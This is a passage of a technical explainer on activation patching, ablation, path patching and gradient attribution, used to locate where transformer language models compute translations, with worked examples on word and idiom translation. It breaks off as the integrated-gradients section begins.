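# Activation patching and integrated gradients for locating translation computations in transformer language models

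## How a language model translates, and three meanings of "semantic versus literal"

Activation patching and integrated gradients are two methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An activation is the vector of numbers that one part of the network computes for one piece of the input. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Integrated gradients estimates how much a part mattered using the derivatives of the output, averaged along a path from a baseline value to the actual one. Researchers have used both kinds of method on large language models to learn where a model sets the output language, where it represents what the words mean, and how it comes to translate a figure of speech by its sense or word for word. The terms "semantic" and "literal" can refer to at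 least three different distinctions, and how strongly this work supports the claim that a model has a "semantic" translation circuit and a "literal" one depends on which distinction is meant. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model gets from a prompt to a translated word.

### From a prompt to a translated word

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that take a text and give a probability for every possible next piece of it. Such a model translates by continuing a text in which a translation comes next. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses a few-shot prompt, which conveys the task through examples instead of an instruction. The prompt has five lines of the form `English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"`, followed by the unfinished line `English: "cloud" - Français: "`, which the model should continue with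 `nuage`.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Nuage" begins with the token "nu", so whether the model translates correctly depends on how probable "nu" is after the opening quotation mark. A word often has more than one valid translation. "Shop" can be "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique" in French, so Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all valid translations.

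Each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the vector has 4,096 entries. It is the start of the residual stream at that token's position, a running total to which every layer adds. Write $r_{i,\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ once layer $\ell$ has added its output. What the layer adds is then

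$$r_{i,\ell} - r_{i,\ell-1} = F_\ell(r_{1,\ell-1},\ r_{2,\ell-1},\ \dots,\ r_{i,\ell-1})$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The list in brackets stops at $i$: a layer can use the current position and earlier ones, never later ones.

Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

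$$\sum_{k \le i} a_{i,k}\, x_k W_{OV}$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector at position $k$, and the learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from it. The attention weights $a_{i,k}$, which sum to one, determine how much comes from each position. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $k$. The MLP, or feed-forward block, comes after the heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function (these numbers are the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix. Both the heads and the MLP add their output to the residual stream.

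In the cloud prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last position, the open quotation mark. The embedding there encodes only a punctuation mark, so attention heads must bring in the output language and the concept from earlier positions. The language comes from "Français" and the French words in the examples, and the concept comes from the token "cloud" a few positions back. This information may move in stages, with one head gathering it at an intermediate position and a later head fetching it from there. The last position is a natural place to intervene because it is the only one with access to the entire prompt.

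After the final layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model emits a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Components only add to the residual stream, so, ignoring a normalisation step, the logit of "nu" is a sum with one term for each head, each MLP and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues use these terms to measure what each component contributes directly. A component can also affect the logit by changing what a later one does. The direct term doesn't include this effect, so researchers have to intervene on the model to measure it.

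### What it takes to claim a circuit

To localise a behaviour is to find which inputs, representations or components are responsible for a particular prediction. A circuit is a more ambitious thing to claim. The glossary in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes it as a path through the components that computes some behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, are stricter. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the routes by which one affects another. A circuit is a sparse subgraph, and it is faithful if the model still behaves the same way on the task after the researcher ablates everything outside it, that is, removes its contribution. Their score for this is

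$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 that it does no better than nothing at all.

A high faithfulness score does not prove that a model handles every example in a dataset the same way. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in one dataset: addition, and a memory task in which the model must recall which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other task. Yet the mixed dataset produced one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher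 who took the mixture for a single task could not have discovered the mistake from the score. Similarly, a dataset of idioms and plain sentences could yield one faithful "translation circuit" even if the model handled the two quite differently.

When two datasets yield different circuits, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that the circuits differ in the respect the experimenter had in mind. Rai and colleagues also compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in syntax, complexity or domain. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit that scored 0.93 on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Sentences with idioms may also differ from other sentences in their length, how rare their words are and where the crucial word falls, and the list experiment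 suggests that position alone can be enough to change the circuit.

### Three distinctions under one pair of words

The "semantic" part of translation can mean a word's content, as opposed to the language that expresses it. If the cloud prompt asks for German instead of French, the right answer becomes "Wolke"; if it still asks for French but the word is "lemon", the right answer becomes "citron". A model may or may not represent content and output language independently, so that a researcher can change one and leave the other intact. Dumas and colleagues address this question with patching experiments that look for language-agnostic concepts.

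The distinction may instead concern the route from a source word to a target word. Rule-based translation systems could look words up in a bilingual dictionary, or they could convert the sentence into an "interlingua", a representation that belongs to no particular language, and generate the target text from that. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) describes a direct mapping. Its method uses a list of word pairs to learn a matrix $W$ that maps a word's vector $x$ in one language to a point $z = Wx$ in the vector space of another, and the word nearest to $z$ is the translation. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that large language models mostly take the interlingua route. In their account, a model converts the source sentence into a shared feature space, which it also uses for tasks in a single language,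 and generates the target sentence from it. Dumas and colleagues point out that a model needs only one decoding circuit per output language if its concepts are independent of language, but one for every ordered pair of languages if translation is pair-specific. For eight languages, that means 8 circuits in the first case and 56 in the second. A real model may do both, and Brinton and colleagues expect a mixture.

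Models also take shortcuts based on spelling. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and tested it with the same kind of word prompt. Asked for the French translation of German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model copied the token "irr" and completed it as "irréparable", which has the wrong meaning, instead of producing "erroné". Copying can also produce a correct answer. Spanish "incorrectamente" is a valid Portuguese word with the same meaning, so the output alone doesn't show whether the model translated it or copied it.

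The third distinction, the one translators usually have in mind, is between translating a phrase word for word and translating what the whole phrase means. Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, give the example "He survived by the skin of his teeth." A dedicated translation system produced "Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents", which translates "skin" and "teeth" literally. GPT-3 produced "Il a survécu de justesse", roughly "he only just survived".

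Evidence about one of these distinctions does not carry over to the others. In the 2013 matrix method, for example, an English–Spanish matrix should map the vector for "cloud" near "nube", and an English–French matrix should map it near "nuage". Content and output language vary independently, but the procedure contains no shared representation of meaning, only a separate map for each language pair. So showing that the output language can be switched while the concept stays the same does not establish whether a model translates through a shared representation or maps directly from one language to the other.

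The route, in turn, does not determine whether the rendering is literal or idiomatic. A model could pass "skin" and "teeth" through a perfectly language-neutral space, one word at a time, and still produce "la peau de ses dents". Conversely, a phrase book is a direct mapping with no representation of meaning, yet it can list "de justesse" beside the English idiom. The output language does not distinguish the two renderings either, since both are French.

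This limits what single-word prompts can establish. "Nuage" is both the word-for-word translation of "cloud" and the translation of its meaning, so an attention head that matters for the cloud prompt may be a good candidate for carrying content, or for belonging to one route or the other, but it is not evidence of how the model treats idioms. Dumas and colleagues note that they studied only very simple concepts.

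### How literal model translations are

The difference between literal and idiomatic rendering is also the one that readers of translations notice, and researchers have measured it for some years. Raunak and colleagues compared GPT models from 2022 with dedicated translation systems, which learn from sentences paired with their translations, and found that the GPT models translated less literally. Annotators saw 100 pairs of translations in each of six directions between English and German, Chinese or Russian, and chose the more literal translation in each pair. They picked the dedicated system's more often in every direction, by margins of 4 to 24. On 5,712 English sentences with idioms, GPT left about 18% of source words without a counterpart in the translation, against about 14% for the dedicated systems, and the estimated quality of its translations was similar or better. Unmatched words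 are only a rough sign of a well-handled idiom, though, because a translation can also depart from the source in ways unrelated to the idiom.

In May 2026, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) reported a much larger comparison. The hypothesis, which comes from translation studies, is that a translation becomes less literal as the translator drafts and revises it. The study used 960 English segments with professional translations into 54 target languages and regional varieties, along with versions of those translations corrected by human editors. Two dedicated translation systems and six large language models translated the same segments. The language models also revised their own translations and edited the human ones, which brought the total to 3.1 million machine outputs.

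Their literalness index combines six automatic measures and runs from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal), scaled separately for each language pair. The measures compare the source and translation by their sentence embeddings, the embeddings of matched words, the share of words that match, and grammatical structure. The best measures almost always scored the literal translation higher, both on 163 idiomatic sentences that each had a literal and an idiomatic translation and on longer texts built from those sentences. The index values for direct translation are below, with ranges covering different model sizes or settings.

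| Translator | Literality index |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.582 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.594–0.595 |
| Gemma 4, small variant | 0.603–0.613 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.603–0.610 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.611–0.623 |
| NLLB (dedicated system) | 0.615–0.619 |

The gaps are small but consistent, and the strongest of the language models comes closest to the humans. NLLB drops to 0.583–0.590 when it samples words according to their probabilities instead of searching for the most probable sentence. But sampling is a poor remedy, because Marmonier and colleagues scored only translations above a quality threshold, and fewer than one in six of NLLB's sampled translations passed. The index measures general closeness to the source, which depends on much besides idioms, and all the source texts were English.

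When the language models revised their own translations, producing up to five versions per segment, literalness fell from version to version. Gemma 4 ended at 0.525–0.535, well below the human level. Marmonier and colleagues take this as the first direct evidence that the hypothesis applies to language models. However, the models could stop after two versions, and there were less than a quarter as many fifth versions as first ones, so some of the fall may reflect which segments reached the later versions. When editing human drafts, the models rewrote 87% to 99% of segments. Human editors were slightly more likely to change a draft the more literal it was, while every model was slightly less likely to, though the correlations are weak (+0.03 for humans and −0.07 to −0.11 for the models).

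Models can revise their translations into freer wording, which suggests that literal output does not always reflect an inability to do better. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark unnatural, overly literal passages. In one comparison, such passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 43% of GPT-4's translations, but in only 25% after GPT-4 polished its own translations. Asking for a natural style in the original request did not reliably help. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the examples from which models learn to translate, over a third of which were markedly unnatural. If they are right, part of what looks like a mechanism for literal translation may be a learned response to the word "translate".

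Language models still have trouble translating idioms and other figurative phrases. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti et al. (2026) examined 100 translations of figurative Moroccan Arabic by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They used the label "literal translation" 43 times and the next most common error label seven times. Across models, most mistakes on *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark for matching idioms across languages, come from choosing a literal translation of the source idiom.

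Automatic scoring can hide the problem. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) tests eleven conventional quality metrics and ten language models as judges on English idioms with literal and idiomatic translations into nine languages. Most of them, especially the older metrics and smaller models, rate the literal version higher. An experimenter who uses such a scorer to check whether an intervention improved an idiom's translation may well record a success as a failure.

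## Activation patching and ablation, step by step

A basic patching experiment runs the model three times, in a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*). In the clean run, the model shows the behaviour under study, and the researcher stores the model's activations. In the corrupted run, a small change to the prompt makes the behaviour disappear. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, that activation carried information the behaviour depends on.

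### One patch from start to finish

The cloud prompt, with its five English–French examples, can serve as the clean prompt. The steps below follow the outline for a simple experiment in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

1. Choose a corrupted prompt. Here it is the same text with "lemon" in place of "cloud", so the right answer changes from "nuage" to "citron".
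2. Choose a component and a token position, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, the open quotation mark.
3. Choose a score. A common one is the logit difference, in this case the logit of the first token of "nuage" minus the logit of the first token of "citron".
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, cache its activations and record the score.
5. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
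6. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head and position, replace the head's output with the cached one and let everything after it run as usual.
7. Compare the three scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The corruption opened a gap of 4, and the patch closed 3 of it:

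$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{2+1}{3+1} = 75\%$$

A negative result would mean that the patch pushed the model further towards "citron", and a result above 100% would mean that it pushed the model past the clean run.

The researcher then repeats the patch for every component and position of interest. Some results follow from the architecture alone, so they can be used to check the code. Since no position receives information from later ones, the two runs are identical before the word that differs, and patching those earlier positions changes nothing. Replacing the embedding of "lemon" with that of "cloud" recreates the clean run and recovers 100%. Replacing the residual stream at the last position after the final layer also recovers 100%, because the prediction depends only on that. In between, recovery falls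 at the noun and rises at the last position in the layers where attention heads carry the concept from one to the other. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with the residual stream, then moving on to single heads, MLPs or neurons once the general pattern is clear. An experiment confined to the last position shows only the end of this process, a limitation that Brinton and colleagues acknowledge in their search for translation components.

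Patching a single layer often has a small effect, so some researchers patch a window of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Patching 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers at once gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers in a window may jointly do something that none of them does alone, so the effect can only be attributed to the whole window rather than to its middle layer.

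Each patch needs its own run of the model, so patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. The interventions in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which include a translation sweep through three families of models, took about 16,500 GPU hours. Gradient methods estimate all the patches at once, and they exist largely to avoid running the model so many times.

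### What a pair of prompts can isolate

If a component produces the same vector in both runs, swapping the vectors has no effect, however important the component is. A patching experiment can therefore find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that deal with who the person is, but not components that make the answer a country, because the answer is a country both times.

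The same clean prompt can therefore be used in several experiments. They suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model represents the prompt's language, and with "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark.

The cloud and lemon prompts make a good translation pair because only the concept changes, while the output language, layout and worked examples stay the same. Patching between them can reveal components that carry the concept, but not those that make the answer French. To find those, a researcher would keep "cloud" and change French to German in every line.

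A French prompt ending in "cloud" and a German one ending in "lemon" make a bad pair if the researcher compares only the scores for "nuage" and "Zitrone". A head that raises the score for "nuage" relative to "Zitrone" could be supplying the concept, the language or both. The pair becomes usable if the researcher also tracks the two mixed answers, "citron" and "Wolke", because a patch that brings only the concept into the German run should raise the score for "Wolke".

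Even a minimal change to a prompt can remove two kinds of information at once. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use prompts such as `English: "cloud" - 中文: "`, where 中文 means "Chinese", and corrupt them by replacing 中文 with "Nothing" to keep the layout intact. But 中文 both names the output language and marks the line as a translation, so a head that reacts to the change may be involved in processing either kind of information.

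*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) uses two corruptions to separate information about the target language from information about meaning. The clean prompt contains example sentences with their translations, but no instruction. The first corruption puts the example translations into various other languages, so they still match the source sentences in meaning but no longer indicate the target language. The second replaces them with unrelated sentences in the target language, which removes only the match in meaning.

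The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, or at least positions that clearly correspond. "Fourmi" and "Ameise" may split into different numbers of tokens, which shifts the position of every later token. Many positions then have no obvious counterpart in the other prompt, though the last one still does.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption affects patching results. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", patching with the logit difference as the score detected only one of the three. When they changed the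 first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. This second corruption changes the names that the name movers copy from.

Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping a word with adding random noise to its embedding, a method that needs no second prompt. On factual statements in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words. In the "Mary and John" task, they used noise to find a head that responds to repeated names, which they missed when swapping words. With probability as the score, they found three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" by swapping, and two by adding noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave clearer results. They recommend swapping where possible, partly because noise may push the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

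### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The steps so far insert a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "denoising". This tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that context. "Noising" is the reverse. It inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary. In the translation example, the researcher would run the cloud prompt, insert the head's output from the lemon prompt and measure how far the score for "nuage" falls.

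Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that noising the head lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2.5, an eighth of the gap, although denoising it recovered three quarters. This can happen if other heads also bring the concept to the last position. One good copy is enough to restore the answer, so noising one head has little effect while the others still supply the concept.

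Heimersheim and Nanda analyse such cases as logic gates. If a behaviour needs A or B, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one has no effect because the other is still intact. If it needs both A and B, denoising either one alone fails because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour.

Their example of the second kind is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Translation could easily have this structure, because the right word depends on both a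 concept and an output language. If the two prompts differ in both, restoring either one alone may not bring back "nuage".

A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. In the "Nobel" circuit, the head holds exactly the information needed, but patching it alone doesn't change the output because it also needs its partner. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, a natural reading that would be wrong about this head.

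A successful denoising patch also needs careful interpretation. The neuron restored the whole behaviour because its patched value was computed from the clean outputs of all the components before it. Late components often look sufficient for this reason, even when earlier ones did most of the computation. The context also contributes. A head that restores "nuage" in the lemon prompt does so with French examples, a French label and an open quotation mark already in the prompt.

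*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree in a simplified model with one block. In general, the effect of patching a component does not bound the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. In some cases, patching any one of several components flips the output, but ablating any one of them does not.

The number of components also depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studies a 12-layer model and treats each neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component. Removing thirteen components changes a prediction, but eight are enough to produce it when every other component at that position is set to zero. The phrase "the components responsible for the translation" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which test the components passed.

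### What an ablation removes

An ablation also overwrites an activation, and the main types differ in what they put in its place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output on an input $x$ into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is whatever is particular to this input.

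| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ only |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$, from another prompt $x'$ | $\delta(x)$, with $\delta(x')$ in its place |

Resample ablation with a matched corrupted prompt is the same operation as noising. Other types of ablation include optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as replacing the activation with the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

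Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value to use for ablation. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation keeps that constant in place. For example, if a head writes a name into the residual stream, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that a name is coming.

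Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because their original sentences all repeat one name, and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. The same problem can arise in translation. If a head signals "French" and the researcher averages its output over English–French prompts, the average will still contain the signal, and the ablation will make the head look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over their "Nothing" prompts, in which no output language appears.

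Inserting an average has the same effect. Lasnier and colleagues patch in a head's mean output over many clean prompts instead of its output on one. This mean can preserve what the prompts share, such as a target language, while the meaning of any individual sentence largely averages out.

An average also makes sense only over positions that play the same role. In ordinary text, the seventh token may be a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position, over 20,000 samples. Wang and colleagues average only over sentences built from the same template, so that verbs are averaged with verbs. Word-translation prompts are well suited to averaging by position because they all have the same layout.

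Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect a circuit's faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablate everything else. Miller and colleagues varied the type of ablation, whether it applied to whole components or to the connections between them, and whether it covered all token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

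Miller and colleagues trace part of the problem to an ambiguity, which they show in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection in this model carries only token-position information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection does not count. Neither answer is wrong, and they conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, the task includes determining that a name should come next, while with mean ablation that is already given. By the same reasoning, a translation circuit found with zero ablation may include the components that make the model produce a word at all, which a circuit found with mean ablation could leave out.

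Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the five most important heads for school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance falls by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% when five random heads are removed. In *Thinking Sparks!*, however, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore uses zero ablation and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head in some way.

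### Patching one route at a time

When a researcher patches a head, every later component receives the altered output, so the result combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its effects through later components. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, alters the signal along one chosen route from a "sender" to a "receiver".

In their procedure, the researcher first runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Because the other heads are frozen, the change can reach the receiver only through the direct connection and the MLPs along the way. The researcher records the value that reaches the receiver. In a final run on the original prompt, the researcher sets only the receiver to this recorded value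 and lets everything after it compute normally. The receiver can be the input to a later head or the final residual stream. In the latter case, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the idea to any set of routes through a network. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total, the final output is

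$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four copies of $x$ are the same input. The subscripts mark the four routes it can take: through both layers, through the second only, through the first only, or past both. To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, the researcher changes $x_3$ to the corrupted input and keeps the other three unchanged. Patching the first layer as a whole would change $x_1$ as well.

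This precision can expose gaps in a plausible explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined induction heads, which continue a repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. In a two-layer model, the few simple routes in the standard explanation accounted for 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding routes on which first-layer heads also process the relevant words raised this to 48.6%. The standard explanation, which attention patterns had supported, was correct but left out most of what the heads use.

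Zhang and colleagues use path patching to look for heads that affect the logit of the translated word. A head that retrieves "cloud" early and passes it to a later head will have little direct effect on the logits, though ordinary patching may measure a large total effect. For this reason alone, the two methods can produce different lists of "translation heads".

### Choosing a score

A patch changes thousands of logits, which the researcher has to reduce to one number. How they do this matters more than one might expect. In the invented example, suppose the vocabulary contains only the first tokens of "nuage" and "citron". The logit differences of 3, −1 and 2 then determine every other score. KL divergence, in the last row, measures how far each run's probability distribution is from the clean run's.

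| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −1 | 2 | 75% |
| Probability of "nuage" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Log-probability of "nuage" | −0.05 | −1.31 | −0.13 | 94% |
| KL divergence from clean run | 0 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 97% |

All four rows describe the same patch. The last three values are higher because they saturate. Once "nuage" is already very likely, a further rise in its logit hardly changes its probability. Accuracy is cruder still. It would score this patch as a complete success because the model now gives the right answer, but it would show no effect for a patch that moved the logit difference from −1 to −0.1.

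Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Like a single logit, it is roughly the sum of the components' contributions. With probability, the same component can look important or negligible depending on the starting point. They note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Subtracting one answer's logit from another's also cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as the effect of a head that favours French words in general.

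The logit difference can also be misleading, because it can rise when only the wrong answer's logit has fallen. If a patch damaged the model so badly that all logits became equal, the difference would be 0. In the invented example, that would count as recovering (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 25% of the gap, even though the patch restored no information about clouds. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the logit of each answer separately.

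Controls help with the same problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch in two ways, first with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains unrelated words, and then on an equal number of random heads. For the cloud prompt, the first control could take the activation from a prompt about "dog". If "nuage" gains as much relative to "citron" as it did with the original patch, that patch is suppressing "citron" rather than supplying "cloud".

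The choice of score can also determine which components are detected. The circuit in GPT-2 small contains two heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping words, they detected both heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability. The right name already had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the second head's effect of −0.022 was too small to meet their threshold. When they used a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the right name's probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

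The choice of metric also affected how important each token position appeared. On factual statements with swapped words, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would conclude that most of the processing happens at the subject's last token, but would be much less sure after using logit difference.

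KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so it works even when the corrupted prompt has no particular wrong answer, as with "Nothing" in place of a language. However, it also registers changes unrelated to the translation. Lasnier and colleagues, whose mixed-language examples also have no single wrong answer, score each patch by the change in log-probability of the correct token.

Results also depend on how the researcher averages over prompts. Suppose a second invented prompt has scores of 0.5 clean, 0.3 corrupted and 0.9 patched. The gap between clean and corrupted is only 0.2, so the patch "recovers" 300% of it. The mean of 75% and 300% is 187.5%, but adding up the scores of the two prompts before dividing gives 86%. Miller and colleagues found the same discrepancy in the "Mary and John" task, where some single prompts produced values in the tens of thousands of percent.

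### From words to sentences

Most of these scores apply to one predicted token. This works for "nuage", whose first token largely identifies the word, but a translated sentence may have thirty tokens. Zhang and colleagues studied single words partly because the words of a sentence and its translation do not correspond one to one.

The first difficulty with patching a whole sentence is that the runs diverge. If a patch changes the third word of the translation, the model continues from a different text, and the fourth words are no longer comparable. Teacher forcing avoids this. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it as appending a fixed answer to the prompt and running the model once over the whole text. This gives the probability of each answer token given the fixed tokens before it, so the clean, corrupted and patched runs can be compared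 on the same answer.

One way to use these probabilities is to score the whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read numbers off bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$:

$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

It subtracts the wrong number's score from the right number's score and computes the recovered share of the gap as in the 75% example. This works well when the number is only a few tokens long. In a long translation, most tokens have little to do with the question, and their small changes can hide the changes in the tokens that matter.

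The alternative is to test a single token, which the researcher has to choose. For example, "He survived by the skin of his teeth" can be translated literally as "Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents" or idiomatically as "Il a survécu de justesse". Both versions begin with the same three words, so a score based on the first token would show no difference between them. They first differ at the fourth word, which is "par" in the literal version and "de" in the idiomatic one. Later words are a poor test under teacher forcing, because once "par la peau" is in the text, "de ses dents" is a likely continuation whichever version the model would have produced itself.

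The best position depends on what the experiment is about. The output language already shows in the first word or so. By the fourth word, the forced text contains three French words, so the model can infer the language from them even if the corrupted prompt hides it. Lasnier and colleagues select the token where the clean and corrupted predictions differ most. They also tried simpler rules, and for English to French in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using the first token gave the same top two language heads. Other positions gave similar top heads, both for the language and for the match in meaning. However, those are properties of the whole translation and leave traces at many positions, while the choice between two readings of an idiom may be visible at only one.

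Teacher forcing also doesn't show whether the model would ever write the prescribed sentence on its own. Testing that requires letting the model generate freely with the intervention in place and judging the output. Lasnier and colleagues do this after setting selected heads to zero, and they use several scores because each misses some kinds of error or confuses one kind with another. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, so it is low both for a bad translation and for a good one in the wrong language. A language classifier detects the wrong language but doesn't measure whether the meaning is right. MetricX, a neural network that estimates translation errors, comes closer to human judgement. Even a neural metric needs checking before it is used on idioms, because many automatic scorers rate literal translations higher than idiomatic ones.

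## Integrated gradients and faster estimates of patching

Gradient methods avoid a separate run for every patch by using the backward pass, which is also used to train networks. The backward pass starts from a score, such as the logit of "nuage" minus the logit of "citron", and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. A single pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to every activation, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activation changed slightly.

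### A linear estimate of every patch

Write $M(z)$ for the score as a function of one activation $z$, where later components respond to $z$ as usual and everything else stays fixed. A denoising patch moves $z$ from its corrupted value $z_0$ to its clean value $z_1$. A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives the effect:

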